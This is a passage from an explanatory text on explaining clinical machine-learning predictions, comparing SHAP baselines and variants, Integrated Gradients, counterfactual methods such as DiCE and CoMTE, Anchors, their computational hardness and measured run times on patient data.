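LIME's equally weighted fit lacks local accuracy, since its terms add up to 45% for a patient whose predicted risk is 50%. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP when the numbers have to add up to the prediction. But it only shows how to divide the payout once v is defined, and v depends on what the model receives in place of an unknown input.

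### The choice of baseline

SHAP software often averages over a background group instead of using a single reference patient. If the eight types of patient are equally common, the average risk is 22.5%. A raised respiratory rate increases the average risk by 10 percentage points if lactate is still unknown, and by 15 if lactate is already known to be raised. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 12.5 points. The table compares this baseline with two others.

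| Baseline | Starting risk | Age | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with none of the three features | 5% | 5 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Average of the eight types | 22.5% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| Younger patient with raised lactate and a normal respiratory rate | 15% | 5 | 30 | 0 | 50% |

All three rows are correct. The top row explains why the patient's risk is 50% rather than 5%, and the middle row explains why it is 50% rather than 22.5%. The bottom row compares two patients who both have raised lactate, so lactate accounts for none of the difference between them.

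As with an additive model, a clinician who doesn't know the baseline could misread these numbers. In the bottom row, lactate gets zero, although the model's risk estimate for this patient would fall from 50% to 20% if lactate were normal. Lactate's contribution could also look misleadingly small if a hospital used only patients with suspected sepsis as its background group, because many of them would have raised lactate. Two hospitals using the same model with different baselines could even show different numbers for lactate, such as 20 points and 12.5.

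The average is a common choice but not an especially natural one. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case. In the example, no patient has a risk of 22.5%. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A hospital screen could report the most important one with a line such as "compared with the average ward patient, whose risk is 22.5%."

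Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a random forest to predict heart disease and used both LIME and SHAP to explain its prediction for one person, Patient 22. SHAP's attributions added up to −19 percentage points, the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average. The largest negative attribution in SHAP was −15 points, for the type of chest pain. LIME gave chest pain type only −2 and gave its largest negative value, −13, to the absence of angina during exercise. In both explanations, the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised the predicted risk, by 14 points in SHAP and 19 in LIME. The two lists can differ even if the software computes both perfectly, because SHAP compares the patient with the average, while LIME describes how the model's output varies near the patient.

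### Correlated inputs

The kidneys clear both creatinine and urea from the blood, so the two usually rise together when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model uses only creatinine and predicts a risk of 30% when creatinine is high and 10% when it is not. Half of all patients have high creatinine, so the average predicted risk is 20%. Half have high urea, and 90% of those also have high creatinine. For a patient with high levels of both, the predicted risk is 10 points above average, and SHAP divides those 10 points among the inputs.

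Interventional SHAP replaces an unknown input with values from the background group, regardless of what is known about the patient. The model ignores urea, so learning the urea level does not change the prediction, and creatinine gets all 10 points.

Conditional SHAP averages instead over patients who share the known values. Learning that urea is high raises the expected output from 20% to 28%, because most such patients have high creatinine. Urea therefore adds 8 points if it comes first and none if creatinine is already known, an average of 4. Creatinine gets the other 6. The calculation is correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model uses urea. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier examples in which conditional SHAP gave large attributions to irrelevant inputs.

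The interventional version is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know which inputs a model uses. Its attributions can be unreliable when a model uses both inputs, because the software calculates them by running the model on invented patients with high creatinine and normal urea. Few such patients were in the training data, so the model's output for them may be little better than a guess.

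The two versions agree when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in its conditional form, but assumed independence to make the calculation practical. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) notes that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional values. TreeSHAP also has a widely used "path-dependent" variant. When it reaches a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients who took each one. Those patients have already passed through the splits higher up the tree, so the result reflects some of the correlation between inputs. Two analysts may therefore report different "TreeSHAP values" for the same patient and model.

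### The cost of exact values

Applied directly, the Shapley formula needs 2^(M−1) sets for each input. With eCARTv5's 97 inputs, that is 2^96, far too many to work through.

KernelSHAP samples them. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but gives each set of s inputs the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to be exact for the baseline and for the patient. In the example, with the reference patient as baseline, the other six sets all have a weight of 1/3 and the fit is 5 + 5A + 20R + 20L. This is exact for the example patient and the reference patient but 10 points too high for four of the other six types. LIME's equally weighted fit has the same coefficients but starts at 0, which spreads the error evenly. The coefficients match only because no more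 than two inputs interact.

Even a sample of sets can require many model outputs for SHAP, because the software has to average each set over the background group. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets and 100 background cases, which means up to 50,000 outputs for one explanation. For LIME, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* used only 200 copies.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that a single run of KernelSHAP also doesn't indicate how far its estimates are from the exact values. They found that LeverageSHAP, a newer method that chooses its sets more efficiently, was more accurate than KernelSHAP on neural networks.

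TreeSHAP avoids sampling. The score of a boosted-tree model is the sum of its trees' outputs, and an input's Shapley value for the model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so the algorithm can work on one tree at a time. Whether a patient reaches a leaf depends only on the few inputs on the path to it. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of each set of inputs, so the algorithm keeps a running total for each size without listing the sets. The running time of the original, path-dependent version grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. For 500 trees with 16 leaves and a depth of 4, that is 128,000 steps, times a constant.

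This shortcut applies to the sum of the trees' outputs. In a boosted model that predicts a probability, that sum is usually in log-odds. TreeSHAP's exact values are then in log-odds too, so a clinician can't read them as percentage points.

Developers are still improving these algorithms. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that one faster successor, Linear TreeSHAP, is numerically unstable, and offers an alternative that also computes Shapley interaction values, which give pairs of inputs their own attributions. For the example patient, compared with the reference patient, these values would give 5 points to age, 10 to respiratory rate, 10 to lactate and 20 to the pair, as the model's formula does.

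### Models with no fast exact method

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for models in general. This means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some versions of the problem are #P-hard, which is probably even harder, because they are at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

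Marzouk and colleagues showed that the difficulty of computing SHAP values depends on the model and the version of SHAP. Interventional values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and ensembles of trees whose outputs are summed. Conditional values are NP-hard to compute on real datasets, even for a single decision tree. Interventional values become NP-hard if the trees vote on a class, such as "alert" or "no alert". *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an algorithm for these voting ensembles, but it goes through every combination of one path from each tree, so it is practical only with very few trees. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues proved that even the simplest version of SHAP, with one fixed reference patient, is hard to compute.

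Shapley values can be hard to compute even for transparent models. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight and a group wins if its total reaches a threshold. A points score that triggers an alert has the same structure, and according to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), computing Shapley values for such games is #P-complete. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports a related result for additive models without pairwise terms. When each input has a short fixed list of possible values, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for the numerical score but is #P-complete for the yes-or-no result. The yes-or-no calculation becomes manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are on the NEWS2 chart. Reading the chart doesn't require Shapley values, and these results matter only to someone who wants to divide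 the alert, rather than the score, among the inputs.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Boetius and colleagues used this in *Verified SHAP*, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for a network's Shapley values. The algorithm groups the sets of inputs, calculates the largest and smallest contribution an input could make in each group, and splits the groups until the limits are close enough. For a linear model it finishes immediately. On tabular data, the standard exact method ran out of memory beyond 2^20 sets (20 inputs, if each input is one player), whereas the new method reached exact values for up to 2^25 sets and useful limits for up to 2^60. It failed on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, including one on hepatitis and one on lung cancer. A model with 97 inputs is well beyond what the researchers tested.

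*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for neural networks whose weights and signals take only two values, provided the width of the layers is fixed. The problem remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. Clinical networks rarely have two-valued weights and signals, so for now a developer who wants exact Shapley values quickly has a strong reason to choose trees.

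### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is a cheaper attribution method for neural networks. It moves from a baseline x⁰ to the patient x in a straight line, changing all the inputs together, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each input on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰) ] dα

The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes with input i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. For the example model, we let A, R and L take any value between 0 and 1. The derivative for respiratory rate at point α is 10 + 20α, which averages 20 over the line, so respiratory rate gets 20. Lactate also gets 20 and age gets 5, the same as the Shapley values for the same baseline. The two methods can differ for more complicated models, but in both, the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's.

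Software approximates the integral with a fixed number of steps. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* used 50 steps, so each explanation took about 50 gradient calculations. Integrated gradients can't explain trees because a tree's output is flat between splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The choice of baseline also matters. Many programs use a baseline with every input set to zero. This represents an average patient if the developer has rescaled the data so that each input's mean is zero, but in the original units it represents a patient with a respiratory rate of 0.

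### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a positive attribution doesn't reliably mean that increasing the input would increase the risk, and that a zero doesn't reliably mean that the input doesn't matter, though people often read attributions this way. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

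Suppose a model predicts risk from heart rate alone. Its average prediction is 20%, and it predicts 30% at both 45 and 140 beats a minute. By completeness, the attribution to heart rate must be 30 − 20 = +10 percentage points in both cases. But a slightly faster heart rate would lower the predicted risk for the patient at 45 and raise it for the patient at 140. The attribution gives only the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average, so it doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a small change in heart rate.

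The theorem extends this to a single patient and a whole class of models. Choose any behaviour near the patient, such as rising, falling or flat, and any attribution. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model with both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell a model whose risk rises with the input from one whose risk falls. In the paper's terms, for any rule that infers the model's behaviour from the attribution alone,

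specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing reaches the same limit. For instance, a rule that detects 80% of the models with some behaviour may also flag 80% of those without it.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that would have to hold for every model in the class. Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval. They then used the attributions to predict whether the output would rise when an input increased and whether it was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because both questions concern the model's behaviour close to the case being explained. None of the datasets held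 patient records, so the size of the problem in clinical models remains open.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs are continuous or take many values, and that the class of models includes lines with bends, which neural networks can produce. Tree ensembles are made of flat steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, although the heart-rate example works just as well for them. Finally, it assumes that the user sees only the attribution, whereas a clinician can see that the heart rate is 45 and knows that this is low.

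Attributions remain valid as a division of the gap between the prediction and the baseline. For linear models they also correctly show the direction of each input's effect, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the inputs. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs can show whether it is sensitive to ten inputs, with no false positives and over 90% sensitivity. A clinician with one question, such as what the risk would be with normal lactate, needs only one run.

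*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result, that separate attributions can't represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, although attributions to groups of inputs can. In a clinical model, group attribution would mean giving one number to creatinine and urea together, as a measure of kidney function.

### Attributions and the causes of illness

Even a perfect attribution describes only how the model uses patterns in past records. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that an input with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something unmeasured. If doctors order a test mainly for patients they are worried about, an order for it can raise the predicted risk, although cancelling the test would not make anyone safer. Treatment can even make a risk factor look protective, as asthma would have in an attribution for the pneumonia model.

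The word "interventional" adds to the confusion, because interventional SHAP changes a number in the model's input rather than treating the patient. The example model's risk estimate would fall by 30 points if the lactate reading were normal, but raised lactate is often only a sign of an oxygen shortage. A treatment that only removed lactate from the blood would lower the estimate by the same 30 points but could leave the patient just as ill, whereas restoring the oxygen supply might lower both the lactate and the danger.

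## What counterfactuals and post hoc rules say about a patient

A counterfactual shows what would reverse an alert, which an attribution doesn't show directly. For the example patient, a counterfactual would be "With normal lactate, the risk would be 20% and there would be no alert." The rules from Anchors show which of the patient's values are enough to keep the alert in place.

### The smallest change that alters the result

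Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect without disclosing how the model works. Their method looks for the altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the patient's data, y′ is the output the user wants and d is a distance. The squared term penalises outputs that miss y′. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The same optimisation software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights can run this search, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data.

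The distance decides what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of input k and the group's median. Dividing by it puts breaths per minute and millimoles per litre on a common scale. Adding absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. The researchers tried several distances on a network that predicts law students' grades. With plain squared differences, one counterfactual needed a previous grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the distance above, the search left the grade average alone and changed the entrance exam score.

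They also explained a network that predicts diabetes from eight inputs by finding changes to those inputs that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. One woman would reach that score with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3, while another would need changes in both glucose and insulin.

Suppose the example patient takes 28 breaths a minute and has a lactate of 3. Lowering the respiratory rate by 4, to the model's limit of 24, would bring the risk down to 20%, and so would lowering lactate by 1, to 2. If the median absolute deviations are 2 breaths and 0.5 millimoles, both changes have a distance of 2, so the two counterfactuals are equally good. On a ward where lactate varied twice as much, the lactate change would have a distance of only 1 and would be the better counterfactual. A counterfactual therefore depends on the comparison group, as a SHAP value does.

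A nurse who saw only the lactate answer would not learn that the respiratory rate matters just as much. Age adds 5 points to the risk, but neither answer mentions it because a younger age would still leave the risk at 45% and the alert in place. Wachter and colleagues similarly point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

### Several answers at once

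Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for several counterfactuals together. It minimises

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the patient − λ₂ × diversity

The penalty falls to zero once the output is clearly on the other side of the threshold, so the search gains nothing by going further. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as D grows.

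For yes-or-no inputs, DiCE measures distance as the share of inputs that differ. The table uses the researchers' weights (λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1) for the example patient, with a penalty of zero for any risk below the alert threshold.

| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate; normal respiratory rate | 0.33 | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| Normal lactate; normal lactate and younger | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
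| Normal lactate; normal respiratory rate and younger | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The pair with the lowest total includes a younger age, although a normal respiratory rate would be enough without it. The diversity term favours this unnecessary change because it makes the two answers less alike. DiCE's final step reverses small unnecessary changes, but only for continuous inputs, so it would not restore age, which is a yes-or-no input here. If the user specifies that age cannot change, the best pair is normal lactate and normal respiratory rate.

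The 2019 version of DiCE starts from random data and takes up to 5,000 steps down the gradient of this total. Like Integrated Gradients, it needs a gradient, so it could not explain eCARTv5's trees. On data about income, loans and bail, nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, meaning they changed the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), however, reports that the valid share fell from 99% to 68% across five settings on a hospital triage dataset, but stayed at 96% or more on three financial datasets.

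Mothilal and colleagues also estimated how much a reader could infer about the model from the counterfactuals. They replaced the reader with a simple program that gives each new case the same result as the most similar example it was given. With a handful of counterfactuals, the program usually predicted the model's behaviour near the original case at least as well as LIME's linear model did, though a clinician may not generalise in the same way.

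### Values taken from real patients

A search that is free to invent data can produce a patient who could not exist. CoMTE, which Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, developed for monitoring supercomputers, takes its replacement values from real cases. It suits hospital data because a ward patient's record, like a computer's log, contains many measurements repeated over time. The basic version works as follows:

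1. It picks donors, which are training cases that the model correctly puts in the wanted class, starting with those most similar to the case being explained.
2. It replaces one whole variable, such as the full respiratory rate history, with the donor's, tries this for every variable, and keeps the replacement that helps most.
3. It repeats the second step until the model's probability for the wanted class reaches a target, which Ates and colleagues set at 95%.
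4. It does the same for several donors and returns the best result, with a preference for three replacements or fewer.

All the replacement values in a counterfactual come from a single donor. A solution therefore always exists, because replacing every variable would make the patient's values identical to the donor's.

For the example patient, the donor determines which of the tied counterfactuals is given. A donor with normal lactate and a raised respiratory rate can supply only the normal lactate, and a donor with the opposite pattern can supply only the normal respiratory rate. In Brown and colleagues' study, the donors came from a random sample of 100 training cases, so a different sample could have produced a different explanation. One of the study's counterfactuals moved a patient below the 95th percentile of risk by combining a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less delivered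 oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure.

Replacing whole variables keeps each variable's history realistic, but the combination may not be. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) applied an updated version of this method to a neural network that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), the electrical tracings of the heartbeat. It changed an average of 2.93 segments, few enough to read. But some replacements contained flat lines, probably from detached leads. One removed the signs of a conduction fault called left bundle branch block but introduced a different fault. Two others, meant to turn an abnormally slow heartbeat into a normal one, changed the model's output but left the heart rate abnormally slow, at about 50 beats a minute.

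Counterfactuals based on real cases can also be invalid, meaning they don't change the model's prediction as intended. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, built counterfactuals from typical recordings of each diagnosis and lined up the heartbeats with the patient's. The share that were valid ranged from 98.9% for heart attacks to 13.2% for enlarged heart muscle.

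### Limits on what may change

The simplest constraints are range limits and fixed inputs. Wachter and colleagues kept each input in the diabetes model within the range seen in the training data, and DiCE lets users set ranges and choose which inputs may vary. In a clinical model, age and past diagnoses are obvious inputs to fix, and so are some vital signs. For example, eCARTv5 uses the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours, and no treatment can change a peak that has already happened.

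Other constraints link inputs. A patient's average respiratory rate can't exceed the maximum, so a counterfactual that lowers the maximum may also have to lower the average. Mothilal and colleagues tested two such rules on the income data, that people can't lose a degree and can't gain one without getting older. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke one of these rules. DiCE removed them only after the search, which wastes the work of finding them. Developers are still adding medical or other expert knowledge to such methods, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on DiCE to do this.

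Which features a counterfactual may change should depend on who will use it. A clinician looking for something to treat cannot act on "if the patient were younger", but an auditor may want that answer because it shows that age alone can decide whether some patients trigger an alert. In Mothilal and colleagues' bail model, changing only one defendant's race from African-American to Caucasian produced a favourable result, which an auditor would have missed if race had been held fixed.

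### Why a lower score may not mean a safer patient

Counterfactuals have the same causal limits as attributions. "The model would give a risk of 20% if lactate were normal" can be true even if lowering the lactate would not protect the patient. This can happen even when all the model's estimates are accurate.

Suppose an oxygen shortage raises both lactate and respiratory rate and is the real danger, while the two readings do no harm themselves. Among older patients, the risk is 50% with a shortage and 10% without. Everyone with both readings raised has a shortage, nobody with two normal readings does, and a quarter of those with one raised reading do. The average risk for older patients with one raised reading is then ¼ × 50 + ¾ × 10 = 20%, just as the model estimates. Now consider two treatments for the example patient:

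| Treatment | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Model's estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raised | Raised | 50% | 50% |
| A drug that only clears lactate | Raised | Normal | 20% | 50% |
| Restoring the oxygen supply | Normal | Normal | 10% | 10% |

The drug makes this patient's data look like those of people with a 20% risk, but most of those people have no oxygen shortage and this patient does. The counterfactual also misrepresents the effective treatment, which changes both readings rather than one.

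A causal model would need to represent the shortage, its effects on both readings and on survival, and the point at which each treatment acts. With such a model, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl answers the question in three steps. It infers from the patient's readings what the record doesn't show, in this case the shortage. It then changes the treatment in the model and recalculates everything the treatment affects. DiCE and similar methods have none of this information because they work from the prediction model trained on the data, as *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses.

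In Brown and colleagues' counterfactual, the model probably gives a lower risk with less delivered oxygen because patients who need less oxygen tend to be less ill. But oxygen is a treatment, and turning it down could be dangerous. Clinicians in interviews cited by Mozolewski and colleagues have raised the same objection, that counterfactuals may be causally inconsistent.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, though they accept that doctors choosing a treatment might benefit from them. They also point out that counterfactuals can help find errors in the data without a causal model. If someone mistyped the lactate value, correcting it changes no other reading, so the counterfactual shows exactly what the corrected risk would be.

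### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed post hoc rules as an alternative to LIME, the same researchers' earlier method. An anchor is a list of conditions that the patient meets and that are almost sufficient for the prediction. Its precision is how often altered cases that meet the conditions get the same prediction as the patient. Its coverage is the share of all altered cases that meet the conditions. The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision very likely reaches a set threshold, usually 95%.

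If the eight types of patient in the invented model are equally common, the possible rules for the example patient's alert are:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% |
| Age over 75 | 25% | 50% |
| Respiratory rate over 24 | 50% | 50% |
| Lactate over 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Age and respiratory rate | 50% | 25% |
| Age and lactate | 50% | 25% |
| Respiratory rate and lactate | 100% | 25% |
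| All three | 100% | 12.5% |

The anchor "IF respiratory rate is over 24 AND lactate is over 2, THEN alert" shows that the two abnormalities matter together, which attributing 20 points to each does not show.

This result also depends on the background group. If 96% of the patients had raised lactate, the condition "respiratory rate over 24" would have a precision of 96% by itself. The rule would then leave out lactate, although the model would use it as much as before.

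For a real model, the software has to estimate precision by sampling. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and runs the model on altered cases that meet the new rule. It focuses its sampling on the leading candidate and its closest rival until their estimated precisions are clearly different. It keeps the ten best rules at each length and extends those. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner, looked for the shortest sufficiently precise rule rather than the one with the widest coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default software still does this because coverage can take a lot of computation. The shortest rule may not have the widest coverage, since one condition that few patients meet may cover fewer people than two common ones together.

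Anchors has trouble with patients near the alert threshold, because almost any change can reverse the result. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a person a 57% chance of a high income, and the anchor needed nine conditions. They suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous inputs into bands, which can create arbitrary cut-offs. The network's output therefore does not necessarily change at the lactate level of 1.4 given in Brown and colleagues' anchor.

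### An anchor compared with a rule that makes the decision

The anchor for the example patient has the same conditions as the one-line alert rule that could serve as a transparent model, but it supports fewer inferences about other patients. The transparent rule ends with "ELSE no alert", so a patient with normal lactate cannot trigger an alert. The anchor has no ELSE clause and covers only patients who meet its conditions. If the black box also raised alerts for very low blood pressure, the anchor would still be correct, but a nurse who treated it as the complete rule would wrongly expect no alert for patients with very low blood pressure and normal lactate.

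A transparent rule also always matches the model's prediction, while an anchor with 95% precision may not match it for one altered case in twenty. Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same patient. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and recommend alerting the user if it happens. In a rule list, the order of the rules determines which one applies.

An anchor at least makes clear which cases it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs and to answer only when very confident. After one explanation of an income prediction, students with an anchor answered 43% of the cases and got all of those right. Students with a LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME, and the students with anchors answered much faster.

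### The cost of searching

Checking a counterfactual takes one run of the model, but finding the smallest one can take many. eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, so there are 97 ways to choose one input to change, 4,656 ways to choose two and about 3.5 million ways to choose four, not counting the different values each input could take.

Ates and colleagues proved that finding the fewest replacements is NP-hard, even for a random forest with yes-or-no inputs and a single fixed donor. Their proof uses the hitting set problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest committee with at least one member from each of several groups. They build a forest with one input per person and one tree per group, and each tree changes its vote if any input in its group changes. The fewest changes that flip every tree's vote then give the smallest committee, so a fast way to find the fewest replacements would also solve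 the hitting set problem quickly.

The fewest input changes that would remove an alert are much easier to find in some transparent models. In a points score, a program can find them by changing the inputs that can lose the most points first, until the total is below the threshold. In a single decision tree, it can count how many inputs would have to change to reach each leaf that gives no alert.

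For black-box models, developers accept a counterfactual that may not be the smallest. CoMTE's step-by-step search takes at most 97 + 96 + 95 + 94 = 382 model runs to make four replacements from one donor, and proportionally more for more donors. Ates and colleagues also offer a faster random search, but they give no limit on how far either search's result may be from the best one.

Fixing an input as a constraint halves the number of combinations to search, but it can also rule out every valid answer. For example, CoMTE is no longer guaranteed to find a solution if age is fixed and the donor is at low risk mainly because they are young.

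Anchors faces a similar explosion, since each of the patient's values can be in the rule or out of it, which gives 2^97 possible rules for 97 inputs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, estimate that the average running time of the usual search grows in proportion to

k × n log(n) × log(n/τ) × T

where k is the number of conditions in the final rule, n the number of inputs, τ the precision threshold and T the time for one model run. Repeated measurements raise n quickly. Brown and colleagues' anchors treat each input at each time as a separate possible condition. With 24 hourly readings of their network's 55 inputs, n would be 1,320 instead of 55, and by this formula the search would take about 77 times as long for a rule of the same length. CoMTE would still have only 55 variables to replace, because it replaces whole histories.

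The time each model run takes matters just as much. On income data, Yu and colleagues measured an average of 0.18 seconds per anchor for boosted trees and 8.51 seconds for a random forest. Their method roughly halved these times by storing partly built rules from earlier cases and adapting them to similar new cases. In tests on a language model, the rules became slightly longer and covered slightly fewer cases.

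## Measured computing time, stability and faithfulness on patient data

Measured times for explaining one patient's prediction range from a few thousandths of a second to more than half a minute. The model, the number of inputs and the software settings affect the time as much as the choice of method, so times from one study are a poor guide to times in another.

### Time per patient and per population

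In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues compared six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They trained three neural networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. StageNet is a recurrent network, which reads a patient's history in order. The Transformer uses attention, which sets how much weight each part of the history gets. StageAttn adds an attention layer to StageNet.

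KernelSHAP and LIME were so slow that the researchers explained only about 1,000 cases per task. They estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, which works out to 7.8 and 1.7 seconds per patient.

Fan and colleagues recommend against both methods for deep clinical models, partly because of these times. But both methods are fast enough for one patient or for a 30-bed ward where every score changes once an hour. KernelSHAP would need about 4 minutes of computing per hour for that ward. For 500 inpatients, it would need 65 minutes per hour, so a single machine could not keep up, while LIME would need 14 minutes.

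Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, or roughly 1.1 seconds per patient. Gradient-weighted attention, which works only on networks with attention layers, was about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients and could explain predictions for the whole population in about three hours.

Fah, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, timed LIME and two versions of SHAP on data from COMPASS-ND, a Canadian study of ageing and dementia. In one comparison, the models used 65 health indicators to separate 116 people with mild cognitive impairment from 60 with no impairment. On four models that were not purely tree-based, LIME averaged 0.16 seconds per person and KernelSHAP 32 seconds. On random forests and boosted trees, LIME averaged 0.20 seconds and TreeSHAP less than 0.01.

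SHAP's speed depends on which version is used. In this comparison, KernelSHAP was 200 times slower than LIME, and TreeSHAP was at least 20 times faster. TreeSHAP works from the structure of the trees instead of running the model on thousands of altered patient records.

KernelSHAP's speed also varies widely. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, used 12 inputs to sort people into healthy donors and three stages of liver disease. On the same patients and inputs, KernelSHAP took 0.12 seconds per patient for logistic regression but 2.05 seconds for a support vector machine. The method runs the model repeatedly, so slower models take longer to explain. In Fah and colleagues' three comparisons, KernelSHAP averaged 7, 20 and 32 seconds, although the number of inputs only ranged from 64 to 75. The size of the background group or the models'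 settings may account for the rest of the variation.

Counterfactual searches on small clinical tables are fast. Alalawi needed 0.22 seconds to find four counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model with DiCE, using a random search that did not need the gradients the 2019 version of DiCE relied on. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, timed eight counterfactual methods on small neural networks, using two medical datasets and two others. Wachter and colleagues' method averaged 0.006 seconds. Most of the methods designed to give answers that stay valid after a model update averaged between 0.02 and 1.8 seconds. The slowest averaged 3.9 seconds and failed on 43 requests when it reached a 30-second limit.

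A fast counterfactual method may describe a patient who could not exist. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), DiCE was the fastest method on four non-medical tables, but between 56% and 100% of its counterfactuals broke rules about which values can occur together. A simple repair method took more than five hours on one table, though filtering out irrelevant rules made it far faster.

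The table gives the time per patient in each study. Alalawi timed SHAP on 50 patients together, so those figures are averages.

| Method | Source | Model | Inputs | Hardware | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a transparent model | No comparable figure | – | – | – | A few lookups and additions |
| TreeSHAP | Alalawi | Random forest, boosted trees | 12 | Colab notebook, processor not given | 0.002–0.007 s |
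| TreeSHAP | Fah and colleagues | Random forest, boosted trees | 65 | Not given | Under 0.01 s |
| LIME | Alalawi | Not specified | 12 | Colab notebook, processor not given | 0.07 s |
| LIME | Fah and colleagues | Four non-tree models | 65 | Not given | 0.16 s |
| LIME | Fah and colleagues | Random forest, boosted trees | 65 | Not given | 0.20 s |
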